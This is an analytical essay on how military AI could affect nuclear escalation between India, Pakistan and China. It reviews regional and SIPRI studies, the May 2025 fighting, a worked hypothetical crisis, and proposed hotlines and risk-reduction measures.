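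Topychkanov worried that immature warning and surveillance systems could raise false alarms, and that an unmanned aircraft or submarine able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons might make a neighbour fear a surprise nuclear attack. He described an escalation ladder that starts with rivalry and rises to covert operations or limited strikes, then conventional war, major conventional war and finally nuclear use. Autonomous surveillance would be useful on every rung, but he expected AI to play only a supporting role. He also warned that states in the region might not climb the ladder in order, because in earlier crises nuclear signals could come at the stage of limited strikes or even before.

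The authors disagreed about the remedy. Yanitra Kumaraguru, a Sri Lankan law lecturer who campaigns against "killer robots", wanted an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, including any whose operator merely approves what the machine suggests. Others thought regional confidence-building measures were more feasible. One of them, the Sri Lankan researcher Malinda Meegoda, wanted those measures to be legally binding too. He argued that political promises leave India and Pakistan room to avoid carrying them out.

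According to Topychkanov, neither India nor Pakistan finds a ban on developing and producing such weapons attractive. This describes India better than Pakistan. *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, by the independent analyst Sahar Khan (2026), explains that Pakistan has been among the more vocal supporters of binding international limits on autonomous weapons, whereas India prefers flexible norms. A ban would suit a state that expects to lose an expensive arms race, so Pakistan's position probably reflects self-interest as well as principle.

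### Pakistan's fear of a precise first strike

Saima Aman Sial of CISS, an Islamabad institute, sets out the Pakistani case in the Colombo volume. Pakistan protects its nuclear missiles by hiding and moving them, but India's proximity makes them easier to find and quicker to hit. If AI improves Indian surveillance and helps weapons recognise their targets, India might be able to destroy many of the missiles with accurate conventional weapons.

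Sial believes that Indian doctrine has already shifted towards counterforce and pre-emption. She cites cruise missiles such as the BrahMos, Russian S-400 air defences, two Indian programmes for intercepting ballistic missiles, and the March 2019 test in which India destroyed one of its own satellites. Each has an ordinary military use, but together they could let India blind Pakistan by destroying a satellite, strike the launchers it had found and intercept whatever Pakistan fired back. India's promise not to use nuclear weapons first would not rule this out, because the opening strikes could be conventional.

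She expects Pakistan to respond with stronger defences or more mobile launchers, and thinks both countries could move towards higher readiness. Leaders would then have less time to decide whether to strike first.

Some of her evidence is weak. She treats India's launch of 104 satellites on one rocket as proof that it could put several warheads on one missile, but releasing satellites into orbit is much easier than steering warheads to separate targets. India's March 2024 test of a missile with multiple warheads is better evidence for her conclusion. She also acknowledges that states may react to what they imagine about a rival's AI, since the real level is secret, and this caveat applies to her own account of India.

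Sial attributes the development of pre-emptive doctrines to India. The note before her chapter attributes it to Pakistan, so a reader who starts with the book's introductory notes may get her argument backwards.

Pakistan safeguards its arsenal by dividing custody of warheads and missiles. The Strategic Plans Division, the military body that looks after the weapons, keeps the warheads, while the commanders of the strategic forces hold the missiles. Sial mentions a "fully automated" command support system, which shows leaders where the country's strategic assets are. On her visits to the division, she saw technology controlling who could enter, and she reports that strategic organisations use facial recognition and retina scans for this. She thinks that politicians will keep the launch decision however little time they have, and that humans should never give up control of it.

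The safeguard of keeping warheads and missiles apart may not last. Pakistan is developing nuclear weapons for use at sea, and Sial points out that these cannot be kept that way. They will take less time to launch, which will leave less time for somebody to notice that a warning was false.

### India's caution and its two rivals

Indian authors in the Colombo volume worry more about whether AI works than about losing their deterrent. In 2018 an Indian defence ministry task force recommended that India become a significant power in military AI, and listed nuclear warfare among the fields. The government's main AI laboratory had worked on strategic systems for at least two decades, but neither Kritika Roy, then at the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi, nor the retired rear admiral Sanatan Kulshrestha named a product from it that was directly related to nuclear forces.

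Roy attributes the gap to the technology, which was unreliable, and to India's procurement system, which is so averse to risk that new weapons arrive slowly. She thought putting machine learning into the most critical systems would take many years and probably need "another revolution in AI". Language models were arguably that revolution, and they came soon after she wrote, which leaves slow procurement as the main obstacle.

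Her best illustration is the American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another in unexpected ways and share prices plunged, with losses of about a trillion dollars by her account. Interactions between autonomous weapons on opposite sides of a border would be even harder to predict, because India and Pakistan will never test their systems against each other before a crisis.

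Roy is more comfortable with autonomy in defence than in attack. She argues that a missile interceptor has to react at once, while a fully autonomous offensive weapon might frighten an opponent into striking first. But Sial counts India's missile defences among the threats to Pakistan's ability to retaliate. A Pakistani expert therefore sees what an Indian expert considers the safer use of AI as part of the preparation for a first strike, and a rule that allowed only "defensive" AI would not resolve that disagreement.

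Kulshrestha wants India to develop "robotic sentinels", armed machines that would guard disputed borders with less risk to soldiers. He cites South Korea's SGR-A1, which can detect an intruder and could technically fire without a human. Topychkanov agrees that such machines would protect troops but thinks they could make fighting more likely. Their sensors may falsely detect an attack, with no time for anyone to check. The other side may also see their arrival in disputed territory as aggression or a sign of a coming attack.

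Kulshrestha also warns that swarms of drones carrying new, highly reactive explosives could soon do as much damage as a primitive atomic bomb, without the radiation. He wants international safeguards against this. He appears to overestimate the danger. The Hiroshima bomb released energy equal to about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. If the new explosives were twice as powerful as TNT, one of his figures, matching that energy would take 750,000 drones carrying ten kilograms each. At his highest figure, a hundred times the power of TNT, it would still take 15,000. The comparison is rough, because many small blasts destroy more than one large blast of the same total energy. A smaller swarm could still wreck an air base or a group of missile launchers.

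### Why many Indians reject "South Asia" as a frame

The Indian objection to the "South Asia" frame is that it leaves out China. Topychkanov concedes that the frame suits Pakistan better than India, because Pakistan's doctrine is about India alone.

Whether the problem is framed to include China affects what India and Pakistan can negotiate. If India buys satellites and software to find Chinese mobile missiles, the same satellites will pass over Pakistan, and Pakistani planners cannot safely assume that India will ignore what it sees there. Limiting the system under an agreement with Pakistan would also weaken India against China. An agreement among all three would avoid this, but Topychkanov reports that China shows no interest in exchanging nuclear data with India. Pakistan would like an arms control agreement with India, but India, the stronger of the two, has little interest in one and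 cares more about controlling the arsenal of its own stronger neighbour, China.

The Indian objection therefore has merit. It is also convenient for New Delhi, because insisting on including China can postpone almost any agreement with Pakistan.

### How the region differs from the American–Russian case

According to Meegoda, a ballistic missile takes less than ten minutes to fly between India and Pakistan, compared with about half an hour between the United States and Russia. Detecting a launch, assessing it and sending orders take up most of that half-hour. If Indian or Pakistani procedures were as slow, the missile would land before the leader had begun to consider how to respond.

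Sial concludes that Pakistan needs better early warning and faster decisions. But India and Pakistan are so close that software that saved two minutes would not make launch on warning workable, and Pakistan could not launch immediately while its warheads are stored apart from its missiles. Better warning would be more useful for telling crews to scatter. A force that can survive an attack doesn't have to respond within ten minutes, so both countries would gain more from protecting their weapons than from speeding up their leaders' decisions.

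Combat aircraft add a further ambiguity because some types can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. India and Pakistan both used such types in the crisis of February 2019, which followed a suicide bombing at Pulwama in Indian-administered Kashmir. Recognition software may identify the type of aircraft from a radar track or an image, but it cannot determine whether the bombs on board are nuclear.

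China, India and Pakistan also dispute long stretches of their borders, and crises between India and Pakistan often begin with an attack by militants. Meegoda contrasts this with the Cold War, when neither superpower suffered terrorist attacks at home that it blamed on the other. He fears that an armed group could use a cyberweapon like Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and that the victim would blame a government. Some participants in Colombo doubted that terrorists would use AI this way. Khan now reports that AI is speeding up the discovery of software vulnerabilities, so terrorists' lack of skill is less of an obstacle than it was, though it is still doubtful that they would want to carry out such an attack.

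Many of the region's analysts explain these crises by the "stability–instability paradox". If both sides are confident that nobody wants a nuclear war, each may feel freer to start or tolerate a small conflict. This is dangerous because even a small conflict involves missiles and mistakes, and the two governments have different ideas of what counts as small.

Mistakes have already happened without AI. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, without a live warhead, into Pakistan. It killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. The accident happened in peacetime, so Pakistani officers could wait and ask questions. Had it happened three years later, they might have had to make the same judgement during a war.

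### The fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India began strikes on Pakistani territory under the name Operation Sindoor. Both sides used aircraft, missiles and large numbers of drones in the four days of fighting that followed. On 10 May, as the two countries struck each other's air bases, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the authority that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that one had been arranged. The fighting stopped that day, after American officials pressed both governments and the two armies' directors of military operations spoke by telephone.

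This sequence supports Topychkanov's warning that nuclear signals may come early. It also shows that an old-fashioned measure can work, because the generals spoke on a hotline that India and Pakistan had agreed to improve in 2005.

The fighting is weaker evidence about AI. Khan cites it to show how quickly a crisis between the two countries can intensify, but she does not identify a decision that AI changed. She is mainly concerned with the next crisis, when automated air defences might give a commander seconds to check a threat. A spoofed signal or a drone swarm could produce a false picture that the commander trusts because it came from a machine. Drones make this worse because it may be unclear who launched them or from where.

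India's and Pakistan's armed forces are both adopting AI. India set up a Defence AI Council under its defence minister in 2019, and Khan lists automated air-defence networks, AI-assisted surveillance and tests of loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target). In February 2026 Pakistan's air force completed an exercise called Golden Eagle, in which crewed aircraft operated with strike drones in an AI-enabled network. The Colombo paper's description of modest and barely visible programmes is therefore out of date for conventional forces, but Khan does agree with it that AI does not run nuclear launch systems in either country.

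### Pakistan's case in Islamabad

The CISS conference in Islamabad on emerging technologies, whose proceedings came out in 2025, presented a more official version of the Pakistani argument. The proceedings date it to 22–23 April 2024, but the keynote speech mentions over 50,000 deaths in Gaza and a "rearmed Europe", which both suggest 2025. The conference preceded the May 2025 fighting on either date.

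General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then chairman of Pakistan's Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee and the country's most senior military officer, gave the keynote. Like Sial, he warned that better surveillance was eroding the secrecy around nuclear forces, making pre-emptive strikes more likely and retaliation less certain. He added that AI tools for uranium enrichment and warhead design could make it easier for new states to build a bomb, a danger that the Colombo authors did not emphasise.

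Mirza also said that Pakistan saw "no space for limited war under the nuclear overhang". The fighting of May 2025 was a limited war between nuclear-armed states, and India may have concluded that such wars are possible. Mirza's other claim, that nuclear weapons had prevented full-scale war for over a quarter of a century, still held. The two claims have different implications for AI, because a deterrent that stops only large wars still allows many smaller ones in which automated systems can make mistakes.

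According to CISS, participants identified AI in India's military modernisation, supported by American cooperation, as a serious challenge to Pakistan's strategic balance. They called for dialogue, mutual restraint and joint research. The speakers included Chinese, Russian and Western experts. Xia Liping, one of the Chinese experts, proposed global arms control for AI together with a promise of no first use, which Pakistan does not make. The list of speakers includes no Indians, so nobody from India responded to the claim about India's modernisation in a prepared talk.

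Khalid Banuri, a retired air commodore who chaired one of the sessions, has made a related argument elsewhere. Dawn's *Diplomacy, new war technology vital to deter India, say experts* reports that he described AI, hypersonic missiles and space systems as a "triangle of escalation" that leaves leaders less time. He wants people kept in the decision-making loop and more spending on reliable crisis communication. India could agree to both without accepting Pakistan's account of who threatens whom.

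### An Indian answer in 2026

Manpreet Sethi, who works at an air-power think tank in New Delhi, published a fuller Indian assessment, *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, in January 2026 (Sethi, 2026). The paper identifies four ways AI could unsettle deterrence. AI could make hidden weapons easier to find, undermine confidence in nuclear command through hacking and deepfakes, rush leaders' decisions, and persuade a state that its rival has gained a decisive advantage.

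Sethi's account of the first danger is close to Sial's, even though she writes from New Delhi and Sial from Islamabad, but she is more confident that deterrence will hold. Li Xiang feared that AI would remove an attacker's uncertainty. Sethi argues that it never can, and that the possibility of even some retaliation should deter a first strike. This is a good argument about a calm leader planning a war, but it is less reassuring in a crisis, when a leader who expects to be attacked anyway may prefer to strike first and absorb a smaller retaliation.

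Sethi says almost nothing about Pakistan in the essay. The examples are the Cuban missile crisis, Russia's Poseidon and the American–Chinese statement on human control, and this choice fits the Indian preference for treating nuclear stability as a global question. But Sethi's warning that "AI have-nots" may adopt a posture of asymmetric escalation seems relevant to the region, because scholars often use that term for Pakistan's threat to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

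Sethi asks governments for more than a promise that a human will decide. She wants them to keep launch systems physically disconnected from warning and decision-support systems, to consider banning the use of AI to draw up the options leaders choose from, and to ban autonomous weapons for nuclear delivery. She accepts that nobody could verify these steps but argues that states should take them anyway, because no state would benefit from a mistaken launch.

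Views also differ on whether better surveillance might help. Topychkanov suggested in 2020 that AI-assisted satellite images could help China, India and Pakistan interpret one another's movements correctly, perhaps under an agreement for shared monitoring flights. A paper announced by Harvard's Belfer Center argues that as India and Pakistan see more of each other, they become more suspicious, until each interprets even restraint as preparation. If a brigade stays in its barracks, for example, an analyst with constant coverage may wonder what it is waiting for. Suspicion seems the more likely result in a crisis, and correct interpretation in peacetime if both sides see the same images.

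### The measures on offer

India and Pakistan already have several agreements to build on. In 1988 they promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of those facilities every January. In 2005 they agreed to notify each other of missile tests, and in 2007 they agreed to reduce the risk of nuclear accidents and unauthorised use. None of these agreements has a verification mechanism. The 1988 agreement covers facilities such as reactors, fuel plants and stores of nuclear material, but does not mention the air and missile bases that were targets in May 2025.

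In the Colombo volume, Sial, Topychkanov and the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich all recommend a regional dialogue on nuclear doctrine that would include AI. It would cost little and might reveal, for example, whether "automated" command in Pakistan means a map on a screen or something more. The book's summary calls the idea relatively realistic because unofficial talks among the three countries have gone well, but its final chapter says those talks avoid nuclear weapons and emerging technologies. That gap matters more than the talks' success, because success on easier subjects is poor evidence that a dialogue on this one would work. China has also long avoided nuclear talks that might seem to recognise India as a nuclear weapon state.

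Meegoda proposes nuclear risk-reduction centres modelled on the American and Russian ones, which exchange notifications through a permanent channel. If an Indian drone lost contact with its operator and drifted across the border, the Indian centre could send a standard message saying what type it was, where it was heading and whether it was armed. A hotline between generals can carry the same message, but a centre's staff would practise every week and would not depend on two senior officers being free. India and Pakistan could start by routing their missile-test notices through the centres, while India and China would have to start almost from nothing.

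Topychkanov's other main proposal is an agreement on incidents at sea, like the one the Soviet Union and the United States signed in 1972 to prevent collisions between their ships. He thinks a regional version should cover autonomous vessels. This is sensible for surface drones, because governments could agree that each is as responsible for an unmanned boat as for a crewed one. It would be much harder underwater. The 1972 rules rely on crews that can see one another and exchange signals, but a submerged drone may have no contact with anyone, and its owner may not want to reveal where it is. Underwater incidents still matter, because a drone that follows a missile submarine too closely could alarm a nuclear-armed state.

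Meegoda warns that even good measures could collapse at any moment without progress on the border disputes. India did freeze a wide-ranging official dialogue after the 2008 Mumbai attacks, but the military hotline still worked in 2025. Narrow arrangements between armed forces seem to survive crises better than broad political ones.

This favours Khan's proposals, which are narrow and fit the fighting of 2025 more closely. She recommends a separate hotline for drone incidents, with agreed procedures for identifying whose drone was involved. She also proposes that automated air defences require a second confirmation before engaging more targets during an ambiguous alert, and that each side informally refrain from cyberattacks on systems close to nuclear command. The air defence rule is the easiest to adopt because each military could do it alone, but an air force that waits for confirmation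 may lose aircraft in a real attack. Commanders will accept that risk only if they think a mistaken war is the greater one.

Pakistan could also review its own nuclear systems for weaknesses. According to NTI's (2026) summary of a meeting on such fail-safe reviews in Pakistan, participants saw them as a useful unilateral measure now that official nuclear dialogue has declined. They wanted reviewers to study how misinformation, human error and short decision times might combine. Syed Ali Zia Jaffery makes a similar case in one of the papers listed in APLN's *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Risks*. In another, Salma Malik asks South Korea to lead work on regional norms for military AI.

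### Whether the standing dialogues have taken up AI

India and Pakistan have long-running unofficial dialogues that could discuss these ideas, but it is unclear whether any of them has discussed AI and nuclear weapons.

The Ottawa Dialogue, led by Peter Jones of the University of Ottawa, looks the most suitable. According to Rediff's *India Pak must restrict nuclear arms race*, participants at its third meeting, in Copenhagen, recommended five steps to strengthen strategic stability and called for talks on nuclear dangers that would be insulated from the political climate. The meeting took place well over a decade ago, before military AI was a common subject.

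The Chaophraya Dialogue provided an unofficial channel when official talks stopped after the Mumbai attacks. It had met twelve times by July 2013 and encouraged participants to pass their conclusions to their governments, according to Jinnah Institute's *Track II Dialogues* (2013). Jinnah Institute's *Chaophraya Dialogue 18* (2016) lists Kashmir, terrorism, trade and transport links, Afghanistan and climate change as the topics announced for the eighteenth round, in Bangkok in March 2016.

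A similar series, the Chao Track, met in Bangkok in June and October 2024. The June meeting dealt with a possible back channel and confidence-building measures. In October, participants discussed "emerging security challenges" and border communication, according to Jinnah Institute's *The Chao Track* (2024). "Emerging challenges" could include AI, but the notice is only a few sentences long and gives no details. The organisers probably have access to relevant expertise. Stimson Center's *Visiting Fellow Research Roundtable* introduced one of the Chao Track's Indian organisers alongside a researcher who studies how emerging technologies affect crises between India and Pakistan.

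India and Pakistan kept meeting unofficially after the May 2025 fighting. The most prominent round took place in Colombo in June 2026. Yousaf (2026), in *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue*, cites unnamed sources who said that foreign ministry officials from both countries attended, along with a former Indian army chief and politicians from both ruling camps. The delegates discussed terrorism, water and crisis communication, and considered how to pass their ideas to official channels.

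The Indian government distanced itself from the talks. Its foreign secretary said that it did not take cognisance of such events, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Distances Itself From Unofficial India-Pakistan Track 2 Dialogue* (2026). In August a junior foreign minister said that the participants had acted in a private capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt says Track-2 dialogues with Pakistan outside its purview* (2026). This does not necessarily contradict Yousaf's sources, because officials in Track 1.5 talks attend in a private capacity by definition. Yousaf's report mentions neither drones nor AI, although a drone hotline would have fitted easily into the discussion of crisis communication.

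## Is the greater danger in nuclear command or in conventional forces?

Pakistani, Chinese and Russian experts mostly fear dangers that would begin outside nuclear command, with a satellite finding a launcher or a conventional missile destroying it. Governments' promises about AI have mostly covered nuclear command itself, and experts disagree about whether governments were right to start there.

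Some argue that AI inside NC3 is the gravest risk, because an error there is closest to a launch. They also consider it the easiest risk to rule out, because no government says it wants a machine to decide. Kimball wants the major nuclear-armed states to start with NC3 by formally committing to human control, although he calls the principle insufficient by itself. Not everyone wants AI kept out of nuclear command altogether. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their 2024 argument that AI in nuclear command brings opportunities as well as risks.

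The other camp holds that AI in surveillance, cyber operations and conventional strike can push a crisis towards nuclear use even if humans make every launch decision. Saltini, in a brief for the European Leadership Network (2025), points out that systems next to nuclear command can affect escalation even if nuclear command itself contains no AI.

The two camps are partly answering different questions, because "gravest" can mean most dangerous once it happens or most likely to cause a nuclear war. As an invented example, suppose AI causes a serious error inside nuclear command in one crisis out of 10,000, and half of those errors lead to nuclear war. Suppose an AI-aided conventional attack hits something with a nuclear role in one crisis out of ten, and one in 500 of those attacks leads to nuclear war. The error in nuclear command is 250 times as dangerous when it happens, but the conventional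 attacks cause four times as many nuclear wars. Nobody knows the real figures, and if errors in nuclear command were five times as common as assumed here, they would cause more nuclear wars than the conventional attacks.

The risk in nuclear command is easier to rule out than the risk in conventional forces, which is a good reason to deal with it first but doesn't make it the larger danger.

### Three places where AI can enter

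In a June 2025 SIPRI paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer name three areas where military AI could raise the risk of nuclear escalation: nuclear command, control and communications; nuclear delivery vehicles, such as Russia's Poseidon; and non-nuclear military systems. They spend most of the paper on non-nuclear systems, which they think researchers have neglected.

Non-nuclear systems matter because they are entangled with nuclear ones. The United States, for example, uses nuclear-capable stealth bombers for conventional attacks on ships. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that AI makes this entanglement more dangerous if both sides believe AI makes non-nuclear attacks more likely to succeed. The attacker is then more willing to strike, and the defender is more likely to assume the worst.

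Su and colleagues cite a dialogue in which Chinese and American experts discussed part of this problem. The experts identified several cyber risks to stability, including spying on nuclear command networks, attacks on shared systems that unintentionally affect nuclear operations, and third parties trying to provoke a conflict. Even spying threatens stability, because a government that finds an intruder in its command network can't easily tell whether the intruder came to read messages or to block them later.

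### Advice that favours action

A military decision-support system can describe a situation, predict what an opponent will do or recommend a response. Chernavskikh and Palayer think all three functions can lead to escalation, even though only a recommendation proposes an action. Labelling a convoy "hostile launchers" on a map, for example, is already partly an interpretation. The layout of a screen or the phrasing of a summary can also shape how a commander understands the situation, and operators may overestimate what a system can do if it converses fluently.

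Prediction is risky for a different reason. Software can work out where a ballistic missile will land because physics fixes its path, but it is much harder to infer whether the government that moved the missile intends to fire it. In a nuclear crisis, leaders usually need to know that intention. Commanders may not catch a wrong prediction even if they understand how the system works, since they may have too little time or too much data to check it.

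Some of the evidence for this is weak. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite the 2024 war games by Rivera and colleagues as showing that language models often chose more escalatory options than human participants, but models played every side in those games, so there were no humans to compare them with.

Their reasons also give more support for a bias towards believing the machine than for a bias towards acting. Believing the machine leads to action only if its output favours action. That is plausible for targeting software, because armed forces buy it to find targets, and a target that is about to move must be hit soon. The screen may not show the consequences of hitting the wrong thing. But a defence ministry could build a system that marked nuclear-related sites and advised delay, so the bias towards acting depends on design as much as on AI.

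The same bad advice is more dangerous in some countries than in others. Chernavskikh and Palayer worry most about Russia and the United States, which can launch within minutes of a warning, and less about China and India, which typically store warheads apart from launchers in peacetime. They also think it matters whether one leader can order a strike alone, as in France, Russia and the United States, or may need the agreement of a group, as in China.

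Storing warheads apart from missiles is becoming less of a safeguard. Su and colleagues report that some analysts argue India is developing the ability to launch on warning, partly because its canister-launched Agni missiles can be fitted with warheads in advance. They also quote Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel in China's missile force, who said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed.

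### Conventional weapons that can reach nuclear forces

The other danger in the June 2025 paper is autonomy in conventional systems with counterforce potential. Russian and Chinese experts also fear that such systems could threaten their countries' ability to retaliate. Chernavskikh and Palayer add that a state with better software may feel bold enough to attack its opponent's nuclear forces with conventional weapons, and the opponent may feel it has to fire first.

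They expect key parts of technologically advanced states' retaliatory forces to survive for now. An attacker who has found submarines, silo fields and air bases still needs enough weapons to destroy them. India, North Korea and Pakistan face a greater risk because their forces are smaller and less varied.

Some American specialists worry that AI and better sensors might expose their own country's submarines. Su and colleagues describe a May 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that makes a case for truck-mounted intercontinental missiles for this reason. If specialists in the country with the most advanced forces have this worry, Pakistani planners are unlikely to wait for proof that India's software works before they react to it.

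### A worked crisis

A conventional attack can be dangerous if it hits the wrong unit, even if it does not threaten a whole arsenal. The following example illustrates this with invented states and numbers.

State A and State B are four days into a conventional war. State A has mobile launchers that can fire either conventional or nuclear missiles. It uses its large coastal radar both to direct air defences and to detect ballistic missiles.

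At 14:00, State B's software combines satellite images with intercepted radio signals and reports six launchers leaving their base. It can identify the type of vehicle but not what is inside. State A is scattering the launchers to protect them, and two carry nuclear warheads.

At 14:05, the software estimates an 85% chance of a missile launch within the hour. The estimate comes from data on the previous three days, when launchers that left this base usually fired conventional missiles at State B's ports. The data include nothing that resembles a nuclear force trying to hide.

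By 14:10, the software has ranked the options. The top one is an immediate strike on the launchers and on the radar that would detect the incoming missiles. The general in charge has about 15 minutes before the launchers reach a forest. A lawyer confirms that the targets are military, and the general approves. A human made the decision, and nobody in State B has used or prepared a nuclear weapon.

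At 14:20, with the launchers still short of the forest, State A's radar stops working. Over the next three minutes, missiles destroy four launchers, including both nuclear ones. State A's leaders have to work out why, but the damage looks the same whether State B wanted to protect its ports or has begun to disarm State A. In the second case, more missiles are on their way, and the radar that would have shown them is gone.

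Suppose that before the strike the leaders saw a 2% chance that State B was about to attempt a disarming attack. They think such an attack would begin like this 90% of the time, whereas an ordinary conventional campaign would cause these losses on any given day only 10% of the time. They should now put the chance of a disarming attack at about 16%. If they had started from 10% because they believed State B's AI could find most of their missiles, the same strike would raise their estimate to 50%, even if that belief was wrong.

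State A puts its remaining nuclear forces on alert and moves more launchers out. Most launcher movements in the data used to train State B's software came before an attack, so the software forecasts another attack, and the general's staff conclude they were right the first time.

Several things could still stop this. If State A has missile submarines at sea, its leaders don't have to act at once. State B's president could also call and explain, but State A might find the explanation hard to believe, and the president might struggle to give one because the general may not know why the software ranked the radar so high.

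Kimball suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. In this crisis, a firebreak might hold back any strike on a target with a nuclear role until a specialist had reviewed it. That would probably have saved the radar, because its purpose is hard to hide. The launchers would be harder to protect, because State B would have to know which ones carried nuclear warheads, and State A has strong reasons to keep that secret.

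### The closest real case

Ukraine's Operation Spider Web of June 2025, the drone attack on Russian bomber bases, resembles this crisis more closely than any exercise does. Ukraine used 117 drones, and an estimated 10 to 13 of the bombers it disabled could carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine seemed to be targeting the aircraft that had been firing cruise missiles at it. But as Wilfred Wan points out in SIPRI's January 2026 paper on escalation across domains, Russia might have concluded that Ukraine meant to damage its nuclear forces, or that Western governments had helped. Some Russian experts raised the possibility of a nuclear response and some military bloggers demanded one. Officials did not join in, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

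Su and colleagues report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones also damaged Russian early-warning radars in 2024 and 2025. Ukraine has therefore attacked both bombers and warning sensors that served Russia's nuclear forces, and the war has stayed conventional.

This is evidence against the view that such attacks lead quickly to nuclear use, but it is an easy case, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up with and Russia had hundreds of missiles that the drones never threatened. A harder case came in May 2025, when Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead, according to an adviser to its prime minister.

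Governments may also become less tolerant of such attacks. Russia's November 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drone strikes among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use. Wan notes that Russian and North Korean doctrines now both allow nuclear use against a non-nuclear state supported by a nuclear-armed one.

### New risks or larger old ones

The main counter-argument is that all of this could happen without AI. Cold War analysts already worried that a conventional operation might look like the start of an attack on a country's nuclear command and make its leaders feel they had to use their weapons or lose them. Wan himself cites Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation* on this point. Ballistic missiles had cut leaders' decision time to minutes long before neural networks were trained on satellite images. In the worked crisis, tired human staff could have made all the software's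 mistakes, though more slowly.

Petr Topychkanov similarly warned in a 2020 SIPRI press release against overestimating the danger of AI to strategic stability, but also against doing nothing. If AI mainly increases existing risks, existing measures for reducing them should still help. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* makes this case for crisis hotlines, military contacts and notice of missile launches.

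Chernavskikh and Palayer ask whether AI creates new risks, worsens existing ones or changes the nature of nuclear escalation, and leave the answer open. Wan (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, goes further, writing that AI and other capabilities are "fundamentally changing notions of escalation".

His January 2026 paper gives several reasons. States have little shared experience of attacks in space or cyberspace, and no settled rules about them. One government might regard an unannounced manoeuvre near a satellite as routine while another sees it as preparation for an attack, and even two ministries in the same capital may disagree. Small cyber incidents may also add up until the victim treats them as an armed attack. Wan therefore wants governments to map escalation scenarios together and to discuss the wider setting of nuclear decisions as well as NC3.

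These are good reasons to look beyond nuclear command, but most concern satellites, cyberattacks and doctrine, and AI plays a minor part. The paper's clearest AI example is the fabricated content that Indian and Pakistani media broadcast as news of victories in May 2025. The paper is more convincing that nuclear war could start in a growing number of ways than that AI is the cause.

Most of the danger seems to be enlarged rather than new, with a few exceptions. Armies have always used decoys, but an enemy who corrupts a targeting model's data can make it repeat the same mistake along an entire front. The two sides' systems might also react to each other in ways that neither side has tested. And an attacker who relied on an opaque system may be unable to explain why it struck a particular radar, which would make a hotline much less useful.

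On present evidence, a nuclear crisis involving AI would probably start with conventional forces. Armed forces already use AI in conventional operations, and they have hit nuclear-related targets in two wars. It is still unclear how much of that danger comes from AI.

### What evidence would settle it

An experiment could test the claim about decision support fairly directly. Researchers would give several hundred officers the same crisis scenario, randomly assign half of them to work with an AI system, and compare how often each group attacked a unit with a nuclear role. Another version could give some officers the same advice from a human analyst, to separate the effect of AI from that of any confident adviser.

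Military records would be the best evidence from real crises. Targeting logs would show whether software or people selected the nuclear-related sites that Ukraine and India hit. Russian and Pakistani alert orders would show whether the attacks changed anything in those countries' nuclear forces. Error rates from warning systems with and without AI would show how dangerous AI is inside nuclear command. Governments are unlikely to release any of this soon. Even basic descriptions are scarce. According to SIPRI's (2026) summary of its survey of AI in Chinese, Indian and American nuclear forces, China and India have published little about their nuclear command.

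Researchers use scenario exercises partly because they can't get such records. The September 2025 workshop in Stockholm took up this disagreement through three scenarios, but neither SIPRI's notice nor Wan's January 2026 paper describes them or reports what the participants chose to do. The project behind that paper continued with a dialogue on 17–18 November 2026. According to SIPRI (2026), experts and policymakers there discussed challenges to the nuclear taboo, including some from conventional forces, and the role of technology companies in war. SIPRI does not say which countries the participants came from.

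Even a full account of the three scenarios would be weak evidence of how leaders behave. The participants were diplomats and experts, and none of them stood to lose a city or political office. They knew that the subject was AI and escalation, so they were probably looking for ways AI causes escalation. Experts from rival states may also try to impress one another, for instance by sounding more resolute than their governments would be. The organisers decide what the software gets wrong and when, so much of what an outsider would like to learn is decided in advance.

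The number of participants is also too small. If 20 people played a crisis separately and none used nuclear weapons, the true rate among such people could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the 20 talked the crisis through as a group, they would provide closer to one observation than to 20.

Exercises are better at finding misunderstandings than at measuring risk. If an American participant sees a strike on a coastal radar as ordinary air warfare and a Chinese participant sees it as the first move of a nuclear attack, both governments should know that, even if only a few people took part. Publishing the scenarios would also let other teams run each one with and without the AI to see whether it made any difference.

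## What could be agreed without inspections?

Rivals can clear up a misunderstanding by talking, but if they agree to limit AI in their nuclear forces, each will want to know whether the others are complying. Inspectors cannot count software the way they count missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, which experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent, and attempts to read a model's inner workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

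Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, concludes that any agreed limit on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellite images could show a rival building silos or testing missiles, but not what a computer is doing. Inspectors would have to read the code actually running on the machine, and a determined cheat could disguise what that code is for.

The need for secrecy makes inspection even harder. If Chinese inspectors read all the software in an American warning centre, they would learn how strong a signal must be to raise an alarm, which would help someone plan a surprise attack. The Americans could also install different software the day after the inspectors left.

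*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the same trade-off in proposals to monitor the training of advanced AI, where each increase in assurance may reveal something valuable. Training is easier to monitor because a large run needs chips, power and buildings, while a finished model can be copied into a command post without any of these.

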